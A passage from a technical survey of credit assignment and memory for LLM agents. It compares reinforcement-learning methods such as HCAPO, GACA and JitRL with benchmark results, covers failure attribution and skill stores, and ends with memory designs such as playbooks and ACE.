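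A developer can avoid the matching problem by saving the state and running several continuations from it. Zhang shows that if two branches start from the same restored state and continue under the same rules, their average difference in reward is an unbiased measure of what the action contributed under those rules. If the developer restores only the text of the conversation, and that text leaves out something that affects the outcome, it can be impossible to tell even whether the action helped or hurt. Zhang therefore treats scores from critics, process reward models and language model judges as proxies until someone checks them against such reruns.

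### Hindsight credit

Once an attempt has succeeded, one can ask whether knowing the outcome makes a given action look more likely. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, build a method called HCAPO on the ratio

ρₜ = *h*(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ, final state) / π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ)

The numerator is the probability of the action given the successful final state, and the denominator is its probability without that knowledge. A ratio above 1 increases the action's credit, and a ratio below 1 reduces it.

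HCAPO estimates the ratio in several stages:

1. It puts the final state into the model's context and reads off the probability of each action the agent took, averaged over the action's tokens.
2. It divides each action's score by the average score in the attempt. Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 become ratios of 1.5, 1 and 0.5.
3. It limits extreme ratios and multiplies each one by the attempt's final reward, discounted for earlier steps.
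4. It compares the results within the group and adds them, with a weight, to GRPO's credit. In successful attempts it drops any negative correction.

In theory, the denominator should be the probability of that particular action without hindsight, but HCAPO's second stage uses the average over the attempt. A routine action that is likely with or without hindsight can therefore get a high ratio without having caused anything.

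Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model succeeded on 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8% of WebShop purchases when trained with HCAPO, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% with GRPO. GiGPO reached 90.8% and 72.8%, about the same as HCAPO given the spread between runs. The researchers copied the GRPO and GiGPO success rates from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods. WebShop attempts took about 5.8 steps with HCAPO and 7.8 with GRPO. HCAPO's extra scoring took 8.3% of training time.

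*GraphHCA* (2026) removes the extra pass through the model. By Bayes' rule, the hindsight ratio equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. For the database agent's decisive query, the ratio is 0.60/0.25 = 2.4, and for the pointless query it is 1. Hindsight credit therefore uses the same success estimates as a critic's credit, but takes their ratio instead of their difference.

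### Mixing coarse and fine credit

Step-level credit is more precise than attempt-level credit, but it may rest on only two or three comparable steps, while attempt-level credit uses the whole group. GACA, the method in *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), mixes the two at each step. It gives step-level credit more weight when the agent's response was more surprising, on the idea that the agent tends to be uncertain where it faces a real choice. It measures surprise as the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens, divided by the average for the attempt. A response of average surprise gets 75% of its credit from the step-level comparison, and one at least twice as surprising gets all its credit from that comparison.

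Ablations, which switch off parts of the method, showed that combining attempt-level and step-level credit worked better than using either alone. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, the success rate was 85.9% with attempt-level credit alone and 84.6% with step-level credit alone. The best fixed mixture of the two reached 93.1%, and the adaptive mixture reached 96.9%. Shuffling the surprise scores among the steps of each attempt lowered success to 88.5%, so it matters which steps get the finer credit.

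The attempt-level control assigns the same kind of credit as GRPO, but it scored 13 points above the 72.8% GRPO score that the paper quotes from earlier work. More than half of GACA's apparent 24-point lead over GRPO therefore comes from differences in training and evaluation. The adaptive mixture scored about four points higher than the best fixed mixture, with one model trained per size.

### Starting near the goal

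Credit is easiest to assign when the agent has few steps left. A reverse curriculum therefore starts the agent near the end of a successful attempt. When the agent reliably finishes from there, the starting point moves back a few steps. Each stage then adds only a few unfamiliar decisions before a part of the task that the agent can already do.

*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu et al., 2026) combines this with restored states. From each starting point the agent makes eight short runs, then tries twice to finish the task from each place they reach. Suppose four runs reach place A, where both finishes succeed, two reach B, where one succeeds, and two reach C, where neither does. Each run's score is the success rate from the place it reached minus the average over all eight runs, which is 62.5%. Runs to A therefore get +0.375, those to B get −0.125 and those to C get −0.625. Each finish is compared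 only with the other from the same place, so at B the successful one gets +1 and the failed one −1. Later the agent starts from the beginning of the task and explores states that the reference never visited.

The smaller Qwen2.5 model's success rate in WebShop was 68.8% with the reverse curriculum alone, 74.7% with the later exploration stage added, and 80.2% with the paired credit used in both stages. The method needs a successful reference for every training task and an environment that can return to an earlier state. A developer can restore a copy of a database, but some actions in a live system, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

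The table gives success rates for the methods tested on both environments. Where published figures for a baseline disagree, it shows the range.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8–77.9% | 77.6–83.3% | 56.8–71.4% | 66.1–75.0% |
| GiGPO (shared states) | 86.7–93.3% | 90.8–95.6% | 65.0–73.8% | 72.8–78.4% |
| HCAPO (hindsight) | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
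| Environment feedback | 95.3% | 96.0% | 75.9% | 78.9% |
| GACA (adaptive mixture) | 96.9% | 98.2% | 81.0% | 83.6% |
| Reverse curriculum with paired credit | 90.1% | 96.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |

The ranges for GRPO and GiGPO are often wider than the gaps between the newer methods, and some WebShop results allow 30 steps where others allow 15, so the table can't show which new method is best. It does support the narrower conclusion that finer credit works better than attempt-level credit on these tasks, because GACA's ablations gave the same result within one set-up.

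### Larger models and longer work

ALFWorld stops an attempt after 50 steps, and successful WebShop attempts often take fewer than ten. Both environments have a limited set of states, which favours methods that match or revisit states. Their attempts are also much shorter than professional software tasks, for which Zhang cites agents averaging about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. We can therefore infer little about a large coding agent from the exact success rates, and the state-matching methods may not transfer at all.

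Hou and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, to fix real software bugs, with up to 300 turns per attempt. The model solved 23.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks before this training, 27.0% after training with GRPO and the researchers' own stability fix, and 29.8% after training with SAO and its critic. SAO was also used in training GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model.

Dong and colleagues at Xiaomi trained the 310-billion-parameter MiMo-V2.6-Flash on coding tasks with pass-or-fail tests and 16 attempts per task. With plain group-relative credit, the model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, fell from 58.5% at update 20 to 50.2% at update 28, and the researchers stopped the run. The model's attempts had been growing longer, and more of them hit the length limit.

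Their remedy, GAGAR, leaves credit uniform within each attempt but changes how much each successful attempt gets. A grading agent inspects all the attempts at a task, ranks the ones that passed, and weights them by code quality. For example, if four successes start with +0.75 credit each and get weights of 1, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.2, their credit becomes +1.02, +0.92, +0.86 and +0.20. The total is still +3, so successes as a whole count as much against failures as before. Training became unstable when the researchers reduced the credit for weaker successes without restoring the total.

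With GAGAR, the model reached 62.2% at update 28 and took 112 turns on average, compared with 132 for the plain version. After a larger run on mixed tasks, the one-trillion-parameter MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 71.9%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol (73.0%) and Claude Opus 5 (74.0%). So giving every step the same credit can train agents on tasks of more than 100 turns, at least when the developers have enough attempts and guard against drift towards longer attempts. Each update in the mixed run used 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or 25,088 attempts in total, over five times as many as in the entire hypothetical training run of the previous section.

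### How much of the objection survives

The 2024 objection is no longer right that noisy credit makes finetuning fail on long tasks, but it is still largely right about the compute required. Longer tasks need more attempts, and producing those attempts took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time in Wei and colleagues' terminal tasks.

A critic cut the attempts needed in that experiment to a quarter, but training would still be too expensive for some owners. The smallest of those runs used 25,600 attempts, which would cost about $28,700 at the previous section's price of $1.12 per attempt for GLM 5.3, compared with $5,400 for 4,800 attempts. An agent that only has to learn one database layout may need far fewer attempts because it can already write queries competently. The gain that Mirtaheri and colleagues got from a few dozen tasks is some evidence for this.

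The objection is strongest for tasks that the agent almost never completes. Better credit assignment within an attempt can't help when every attempt in the group gets zero reward. The developer then needs partial rewards, successful examples to start from, or an easier version of the task, all of which require knowledge of the task that the final reward doesn't provide.

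## Assigning credit when the weights stay fixed

An agent that adapts in context needs no gradient step, but it still has to work out what caused an outcome. Suppose the database agent reports an average electronics price of $4,599 after 12 queries and then learns only that the answer is wrong. It may have picked the wrong table, filtered out the wrong rows or read cents as dollars. If the mistake was reading cents as dollars, a note to filter rows more carefully won't stop the agent from repeating it, but a note that electronics prices are in cents will.

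Finetuning reduces noise in credit assignment by averaging over thousands of attempts. A note usually comes from one attempt or a few, so mistakes in assigning credit don't average out. But whoever writes the note can use everything in the trajectory, such as error messages and odd-looking values, as well as the final reward. Credit can be based on a model's explanation of the trajectory, the rewards that follow the use of a stored skill, or the results of similar past actions.

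### Explanations written by the model

Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023) is the best-known early method. When an attempt fails, the model rereads the trajectory, writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do differently, and retries the task with the note in its context. For example, an agent that couldn't open a door might note that it has to find the key first.

The notes help on average but can hurt performance on some tasks. Nottingham and colleagues tested Reflexion with GPT-4 in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulator of school science tasks scored from 0 to 100. Reflexion averaged 39.4 across 18 types of task, compared with 29.6 for an agent that reasoned before each action but kept no notes. But on the task of finding a living thing, Reflexion scored 16.4, compared with 53.3 for the agent without notes.

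Reflexion needs a signal that the attempt failed, and its notes are used only for the task that produced them. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) removes both restrictions. After each task, a language model reads the request and the trajectory and judges whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. It then extracts several lessons, recording strategies to repeat if the agent succeeded and mistakes to avoid if it failed. When a new task arrives, the software finds the most similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions.

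With these lessons, success on the WebArena browser tasks rose from 40.5% to 48.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 41.7% to 46.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On real software bugs, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate rose from 34.2% to 38.8%. Lessons from failed attempts contributed to the improvement on WebArena's shopping tasks, where the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time with no memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures.

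The model that judged success was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. To see how much this mattered, the researchers replaced its verdicts with the true ones and flipped a set share of them at random. Results were best with no errors but similar for any accuracy between 70% and 90%, possibly because a lesson about how a website works can be useful even if the verdict on the attempt was wrong.

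Random flips probably do less harm than a real judge's errors, which tend to go in one direction. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, asked six leading models to tell failed attempts at software tasks from correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 31.7% of the failures, so a memory that relied on its verdicts would record many failed attempts as strategies to repeat. GPT-5.5 caught 82.0%, but about two in five of the attempts it flagged as failures were correct.

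Comparing several attempts at the same task gives better evidence than examining one. In an extension of ReasoningBank, the agent makes five attempts, and a model looks for reasoning that recurs across them and discards what appears to be chance. A single attempt chosen at random then succeeded on 53.0% of shopping tasks, up from 49.7%. The method borrows GRPO's idea of scoring an attempt against others at the same task, but it requires several attempts per task.

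### How well models find the faulty step

Learning from a failure depends on finding the right cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest step at which correcting the agent's action would turn the failure into a success. The researchers collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure.

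They then had GPT-4o search the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it noticed a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. At best, it named the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. On logs of at most ten steps, a random guess finds the right step 19% of the time, but GPT-4o found it only about 13% of the time when it read the whole log. On logs of more than 90 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

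*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ran the same test, Who&When, with three newer models. Choosing between halves now found the step in 31.5% to 37.5% of cases. Reading the whole log at once, which is closest to what Reflexion does, found it in only 14.7% to 17.9%.

Their own method, DeFA, reached 48.9% to 52.7% accuracy. It first links each step to the earlier steps it took information from, then marks suspicious steps and traces where their information came from and how later steps used it. In one log, a web-browsing agent fetched a table of films at step 12, a second agent left out an entry when it compared two rankings at step 16, and the system gave the wrong count at step 19. The links led DeFA to step 16, the same step the experts had identified. When the researchers hid these traces from the model that makes the final choice, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%, although the model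 had the same steps to choose from.

Other tests from 2026 use longer attempts. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 labelled failures, with the root cause a median of 48 steps before the end. Rahman and colleagues labelled the first mistake in single agents' attempts at software and terminal tasks. The table also includes *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a method tested on seven datasets ranging from household tasks to software engineering.

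| Test | Length | Best score for naming the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When in 2025 | up to 130 steps | 14.2% |
| Who&When in 2026 | up to 130 steps | 52.7% |
| Who&When in 2026, longest logs | 33 to 130 steps | 17.2% |
| *LongRCA Bench* | cause a median of 48 steps before the end | 24.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, software | 28 steps on average | 26.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues, terminal | 33 steps on average | 32.3% |
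| *TRAJDEBUG*, seven datasets | varies | 34.1% on average |

So on attempts of about 30 steps or more, the best methods name the wrong step at least two times out of three.

A lesson may still help if it blames a step close to the right one. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of the failed software attempts and came within three steps in 48.7%. But Rahman and colleagues also found that about 43% of failed attempts had no single turning point, so any note that blames one step is a simplification. They found, too, that the errors that are easiest to see are often consequences of earlier ones. Mistakes in carrying out actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, were the largest group, but only 35% of them were new errors. The rest followed from an earlier error, often a false belief, which a note warning against the invalid command would not correct.

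Some published scores are much higher, but they come from failures that researchers created by inserting an error into an attempt. DeFA found 80.3% of the errors in one such test, Who&When Pro. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, showed that finding inserted errors can require little understanding. They trained a simple classifier that scores the wording of each step's reasoning on its own, so it can't check one step against another. It still found 95% to 100% of the inserted errors in two of the eight agent systems in Who&When Pro. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. The natural failures in the table are therefore a better guide to how often these methods would find an agent's own mistakes.

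Better diagnosis seems to produce better lessons. Deng and colleagues replaced the usual failure analysis in Trace2Skill, a method that turns trajectories into written skills, with DeFA. Accuracy on 100 new spreadsheet tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points across the four set-ups they tried. DeFA also explains each failure more fully, so the improvement may not come only from finding the right step.

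### Returns attached to stored skills

An agent can also let later rewards decide which lessons to keep, whatever explanation came with them. Skill Set Optimization, or SSO, is the method that Nottingham and colleagues proposed as an alternative to finetuning. A skill in SSO consists of a starting state, a subgoal and a list of instructions for reaching it. After every attempt, the method updates its set of skills:

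1. It takes every stretch of two to five consecutive steps from the latest attempt and finds the most similar stretch of the same length in each of the last ten attempts. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between numerical representations (embeddings) of the states and of the actions.
2. It scores each pair as state similarity + action similarity + 0.1 × reward + 0.01 × length, where the reward is the discounted reward that followed.
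3. It searches for the set of pairs with the highest total score in which no two stretches overlap. Pairs that it chose after earlier attempts compete again.
4. The language model reads both stretches in a pair and writes one subgoal and one list of instructions that fit both.
5. While the agent works, the software gives it up to three skills whose starting states resemble the current state. Before each action, the agent reports which subgoal it is pursuing, if any. SSO adds the discounted reward from then on to that skill's total, and deletes the skill if the total is zero or less.

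Using pairs helps because something that worked in two attempts is less likely to be a coincidence, and instructions that fit both tend to leave out details specific to one. In a skill for measuring a melting point, for example, the agent focuses on the thermometer, focuses on the substance, moves the substance to the stove and turns the stove on. Without such a skill, GPT-4 often got stuck on the unintuitive "focus" command.

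SSO was tested in ScienceWorld for adaptation and transfer. In the adaptation test, the agent had five attempts at each test task and could learn between them. In the transfer test, it practised on ten variants of a task for 30 attempts, then faced variants it had not seen. The main baseline was CLIN, which stores notes on how actions depend on one another. All the agents used GPT-4.

| Method | Adaptation | Transfer |
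|---|---|---|
| No learning | 29.6 | not tested |
| Reflexion | 39.4 | not tested |
| CLIN | 62.2 | 52.7 |
| SSO | 83.7 | 60.1 |

SSO's lead on new variants was about a third of its lead on repeated ones, and CLIN did better than SSO on seven of the 18 transfer tasks. The researchers could not afford to repeat the runs, so the smaller differences may be chance. In a custom level of the game NetHack, where they did repeat the training, SSO beat the alternatives by 40%. Performance fell whenever the researchers switched off the deletion of skills with poor returns, the use of rewards in scoring or the search for similar pairs, though it usually stayed above that of an agent with no skills. Deletion mattered slightly more than the other parts of the method.

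SSO assigns credit based on the agent's own report of which skill it is using. For three skills that the researchers checked, these reports were correct only 68% to 71% of the time. When a report is wrong, the reward goes to another skill or to none. A useless skill that the software offers alongside a good one can then collect enough reward to be kept. The researchers also suspect that skills help even when the agent doesn't report using them, and those skills then receive no credit.

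Even an accurate report would not show which skills caused the reward. A skill gets credit for all the discounted reward that follows it, including reward the agent would have earned anyway. This is the same weakness as GRPO's uniform credit, except that discounting favours skills used shortly before the reward. SSO also works best when the environment rewards subgoals, which the database test does not do.

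### Action values from past experience

A skill may work well in one state and badly in another, but its running total is the same in both. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how good each possible action is in the agent's current state. Its method, JitRL, keeps the weights fixed and changes the agent's probability of choosing each action.

After each attempt, a language model gives every action a score from −3 to +3, depending on how useful the action was and how certain the model is. An action's return is its own score plus the scores of later actions, discounted so that distant ones count less. The software stores each state, action and return. It also simplifies the states so that similar situations match. On a website, for example, it replaces the customer number in the address with a placeholder, so that the pages for editing two different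 customers match.

When the agent has to act, the software retrieves up to ten records from the most similar past states. Suppose it finds five. In three of them the agent opened the catalogue, with returns of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. In the other two it opened the marketing page, with returns of 0.8 and 1.0. The average return of all five, 0.6, is the estimated value of the state. Opening the catalogue averaged 0.4, so its advantage *A* is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Opening the marketing page averaged 0.9, so its advantage is 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3.

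The agent should now favour the marketing page, but not completely, because the estimate rests on few records and the model's own preference also carries information. Let π₀(*a*) be the probability that the model gives to action *a*. JitRL looks for new probabilities π(*a*) that maximize

Σₐ π(*a*) *A*(*a*) − λ Σₐ π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*))

The first sum is the average advantage. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when π equals π₀ and grows as they become more different. The number λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the model's preferences.

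The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a term μ(Σₐ π(*a*) − 1), where μ is a Lagrange multiplier. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(*a*) to zero gives

*A*(*a*) − λ log(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)) − λ + μ = 0

and therefore

log π(*a*) = log π₀(*a*) + *A*(*a*)/λ + (μ − λ)/λ

The last term is the same for every action, so it only rescales the probabilities to make them add up to 1. That leaves the rule

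π(*a*) ∝ π₀(*a*) · exp(*A*(*a*)/λ)

Because the quantity to maximize is concave, this solution is the maximum.

Suppose the model gives the catalogue a probability of 0.6 and the marketing page 0.4, and λ is 0.5. The rule multiplies 0.6 by exp(−0.4) to get 0.402, and 0.4 by exp(0.6) to get 0.729. Dividing both by their sum, 1.131, gives about 0.36 for the catalogue and 0.64 for the marketing page. The objective is then about 0.06, compared with 0 if the agent keeps its old probabilities. If the agent always chose the marketing page, the average advantage would rise to 0.3, but the penalty would be 0.46 and the objective −0.16. With λ = 2, the probabilities would move only to 0.54 for the catalogue and 0.46 for the marketing page.

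The formula is exact, but the advantages it uses are estimates. The researchers prove that the estimates converge to the true values as the number of similar records grows without limit, but in practice the agent uses ten. JitRL also divides the advantages at each step by the largest one in absolute value, so the largest is always close to +1 or −1. A tiny difference between two actions can therefore shift the probabilities as much as a large one.

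The rule also needs π₀. JitRL has the model choose from a numbered list of actions, reads the probability of each number and lets the software make the final choice. Many closed models don't provide these probabilities, so for them the method asks the model to rate its confidence in each action from 0 to 100 and converts the ratings into scores. These ratings may differ from the model's actual probabilities of choosing each action.

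### What JitRL gained and what it cost

Li and colleagues gave an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash five attempts at each WebArena task and 50 attempts at each of three text adventure games from the Jericho set. The game columns show average scores.

| Method | WebArena, all attempts | WebArena, fifth attempt | Library | Zork 1 | Zork 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 35.6% | 36.3% | 10.0 | 8.5 | 0.2 |
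| Past transcripts in context | 41.4% | 43.0% | 13.2 | 22.9 | 1.0 |
| Reflexion | 41.1% | 42.1% | 15.4 | 26.1 | 1.4 |
| EvoTest (rewrites prompt and settings) | 39.2% | 42.5% | 21.5 | 46.8 | 2.6 |
| JitRL | 47.0% | 51.4% | 25.9 | 53.0 | 3.1 |

More of the improvement comes from the retrieved experience than from the rule that adjusts the probabilities. On WebArena's shop administration site, the agent succeeded on 39.5% of tasks with no memory, 48.4% with the experience in its prompt, and 52.3% when the same experience was used to adjust its probabilities instead. On the copy of the discussion site Reddit, the figures were 39.6%, 54.6% and 57.6%. An owner who can't get probabilities from a closed model could therefore keep most of the benefit by showing the agent its past results as text.

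Whether JitRL outperforms finetuning depends on the base model. On 165 held-out browser tasks, JitRL with Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 46.1% for Llama 3.1 70B finetuned with WebRL, a reinforcement learning method for web agents. When JitRL also used Llama 3.1 70B and the same practice tasks as WebRL, its success rate was 40.9%. Llama 3.1 70B alone scored 12.7%.

Training WebRL took about 154 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, at an estimated cost of $9,900, while collecting JitRL's experience cost about $200. JitRL achieved about 84% of the gain from training for 2% of the cost. When both methods used an eight-billion-parameter model and could learn from only five attempts at each test task, JitRL scored 33.0% and WebRL 27.3%.

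The games show a similar trade-off. With the same 32-billion-parameter model, JitRL averaged 42.1 on Zork 1 and GRPO averaged 16.2. GRPO reached 40.7 after the researchers tried other training settings, but it used 3,200 attempts, 64 times as many as JitRL's 50. That is a serious drawback for an agent that meets each task only a few times.

### How the three kinds of credit fail

A wrong explanation can keep causing errors for a long time. ReasoningBank adds new lessons without removing old ones, so a false lesson can return whenever a similar task comes up. On WebArena's map tasks, Reflexion's success rate on the fifth attempt was 27.3%, below the 31.3% of an agent with no memory. Li and colleagues attribute this to misleading reflections. A false lesson is hard to spot because it usually reads as plausibly as a true one, but a person who knows the database can read it and correct it.

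When an agent misreports which skill it used, the error does less damage to any single attempt, since the skill itself may be sound. But it corrupts the process meant to clean up the skill store, because good skills lose credit and bad ones gain it. More attempts help only if the misreports are random. If the agent regularly confuses the same two skills, the wrong one keeps getting the credit.

When the match is poor, the agent gets a number that looks precise but comes from a different situation. JitRL's results were worse and less steady when the researchers matched game states by embeddings instead of by the words they contain. They attribute this to places that have similar descriptions but are in different parts of the game. JitRL worked best with 8 to 14 records, because fewer made the estimates noisy and more brought in irrelevant states. A language model also scores the individual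 actions, so those scores have the same weakness as written explanations. JitRL can reuse any action in its records, but it can't find one that the model would never propose.

In the database test, the three respond differently when the switch to a new price column makes a lesson out of date. Suppose the agent still uses the old column and learns that its answer is wrong.

An agent that writes explanations could recover after this one failure if it compares the two columns and notes which is current. If it instead blames the conversion from cents, it will write a false lesson that may make other answers wrong too.

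SSO would keep the skill that uses the old column. A wrong answer in this test earns zero reward, so a skill whose total was positive before the change keeps a positive total however often it fails afterwards. Judging each skill by its recent average reward would solve this.

JitRL would at first steer the agent away from the new column. Suppose the software retrieves ten records of successful uses of the old column, each with a return of +1. The state and the old column then both have a value of 1, so the old column has an advantage of 0. With the settings for websites, an action that has no records gets a value of 0 in 95% of cases, and in those cases the new column has an advantage of −1. If each failure has a return of −1, the new column's advantage becomes positive only when at least six of the ten retrieved records are failures. Until then, the agent depends on the bonus that JitRL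 gives untried actions in the other 5% of cases, or on the model's own preference being strong enough to override the records.

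## Writing, storing and retrieving lessons

Suppose the database agent has correctly traced its wrong answer of $4,599 to electronics prices being in cents. The lesson will help only if the agent's software saves it, keeps it intact through later edits and puts it in the context when a similar question comes up.

### What to keep

An agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next, a difficulty central to Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026). *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) illustrates it with results from an Anthropic experiment with the video game Pokémon Red, in which each model began with a memory folder that it could read and edit. An older model kept 413 memory files, while a newer one kept 10 and got much further.

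According to *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an article about the research in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the older model was Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the newer one was Claude Fable 5. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had 413 files in 225 folders and had won one badge, the game's marker of progress. Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus a summary file at the top, and had won four badges.

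In Pokémon, Sonnet 3.7 wrote a file for every battle, item and character. The state of the game kept changing, so the files went out of date, and the model spent more and more of its effort on them. Around step 10,000 it started its fourth master folder, and over the next 17 steps it created six files and deleted nine without making a move in the game. Fable 5 saved what the screen doesn't show, such as plans, routes and tested tactics. For instance, after failing seven times to catch an easy Pokémon, it noted that changing the timing of its button presses had worked at once.

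The two models differ in much more than their note-taking, so the badges don't measure the value of a small memory. Measuring that would require giving the same model both folders. The 17 wasted steps are better evidence, because they show directly how a large memory can take time away from the task.

The same principle suggests that the database agent should save the unit of the electronics prices before it saves table names. It discovered the unit by getting a question wrong, which lost it the whole point, whereas it can look up a table's name again with one query, which loses it a fifteenth of a point.

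Anthropic also tested several Claude models on the database questions from Continual Learning Bench. Each question started a new session, and only the memory folder carried over. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 5 was the first model to write entries that mostly contained a rule and the evidence for it, along with answers to earlier questions and warnings about traps. 机器之心 reports that Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 both lost most of the benefit of memory when the researchers told them to record only failures, probably because successful queries contain the table names and conversions needed for later questions.

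Older models need more direction. Sonnet 4.6 read its memory before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times in ten without a reminder. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to read its files first and test its guesses nearly doubled its score. Lorica reports that an older model's score rose from 0.364 to 0.641.

### One failed query in eight forms

The table shows how the lesson about cents might look in different kinds of memory. The wording is illustrative.

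| Form | Example system | What the memory would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trajectory | a searchable log | All 12 queries with their results, the answer $4,599 and the verdict that it was wrong |
| Causal insight | CLIN | "Dividing electronics prices by 100 should be necessary to report them in dollars." |
| General rule | ExpeL | "Check the unit of a price column before averaging it." |
| Executable skill | Voyager | A function, `average_price(group)`, that divides by 100 when the group is electronics |
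| Workflow | Agent Workflow Memory | "To average prices for {product group}: find its table, check the unit, convert to dollars, average." |
| Playbook entry | ACE | "[sql-00017] helpful=3 harmful=0: Electronics prices are in cents. Prices in the other groups are in dollars." |
| Evolved system prompt | GEPA | One sentence about units within a full set of instructions |
| Retrieved case | Memento | The question, the agent's plan and a reward of 0 |

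CLIN, ExpeL, Voyager and Agent Workflow Memory date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models have made their scores obsolete, but current agents still use their formats.

CLIN (2023) kept a short list of causal statements and rewrote it after every attempt. Each statement took the form "X is necessary to Y" or "X does not contribute to Y", and the words "may" and "should" indicated the level of confidence.

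ExpeL (2023) first collected successful and failed attempts at practice tasks. A language model then compared a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task, and looked for patterns across groups of successes. It could add a rule, edit one, or vote for or against one. Each rule started with a count of two, which rose with each vote for it and fell with each vote against it, and ExpeL deleted the rule when the count reached zero. On a new task, the agent read all surviving rules and the most similar successful trajectories.

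Voyager (2023) had GPT-4 play Minecraft and save its skills as JavaScript programs. It stored a program only after a separate check confirmed that it worked, and it retrieved programs by comparing their descriptions with the new task. New skills could call old ones, so the agent built complicated procedures out of simple ones. Agent Workflow Memory (2024) extracted routines from browser trajectories and replaced specific details, such as a product's name, with placeholders. It completed 35.5% of WebArena tasks, compared with 23.5% for the same kind of agent without workflows.

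Voyager and Agent Workflow Memory store procedures that worked, so the agent would have to answer a price question correctly before either could save anything. CLIN can write an insight straight after a failed query.

More recent evidence conflicts on how general a lesson should be. *ArcMemo* (2025) stored individual abstract ideas from solved visual puzzles instead of whole solutions tied to particular puzzles. This raised the score on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzle benchmark from 55.17 to 59.33. It was the only memory design in the comparison that beat an agent with no memory at every amount of computation tested.

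General lessons did much worse in Continual-ARC, a 2026 benchmark in which puzzles return later with new inputs. For each puzzle, the agent has a budget of 16 wrong submissions or requested demonstrations. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post about the benchmark, describes an agent whose skill files reached the model on almost all of 175 returns. The files held general advice and saved essentially none of the budget. When the researchers told the same kinds of agents to keep one runnable program per puzzle, the agents saved 17% to 62% of the budget that learning could save.

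The two results are consistent if what matters is whether tasks repeat. ArcMemo's puzzles were new, so old solutions rarely matched, while Continual-ARC repeated the same rule with a different grid. If users keep asking about electronics prices, an agent's owner should store the function or the exact conversion. A general reminder to check units would be more useful to an agent that moves to a new database each week.

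Executable skills can account for much of what an agent does on long tasks. Karten reports in *Continual Harness* that 62% of an agent's executed actions across 25 games came from skills it had saved. This figure measures how often the agent used the skills, and it might have played as well without them.

Storing raw trajectories avoids choosing a form in advance. In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, a post on the blog of the agent software company Hatchery, Kumar (2026) argues that an agent should search its own event logs and compress them only once it knows the question. He reports that this gives the best results on all the major memory benchmarks, and that reorganizing memory between sessions adds nothing for strong models. But finding a past event in a log is easier than drawing a lesson from it, so an agent that does well at recall may not do better on later tasks.

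Agents can also copy the faults in a trajectory. Xiong and colleagues found in 2025 that the more closely a stored task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, errors included. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent may misapply even a skill taken from one successful trajectory, by replaying it in a situation that it no longer fits.

### Editing a playbook entry by entry

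The simplest way to update a memory is to ask a model to rewrite all of it after each task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic Context Engineering* that a single rewrite can destroy most of the memory. They ran Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method that works this way, on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps. At step 60 the memory had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At step 61 the model rewrote the memory as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of an agent with no memory.

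Their own method, ACE, keeps a playbook, a list of separate entries. Each entry has an identifier, a short lesson, and two counters for how often it helped and how often it misled the agent. Three roles, which can all use the same model, update the list:

1. The generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context and marks which entries were useful or misleading.
2. The reflector reads the trajectory, along with the correct answer or the results of running the agent's code. It works out what went right or wrong and writes down the lessons, revising them up to five times.
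3. The curator compares these lessons with the playbook and writes a few candidate entries.
4. Ordinary software, with no language model, appends the new entries and updates the counters on old ones.
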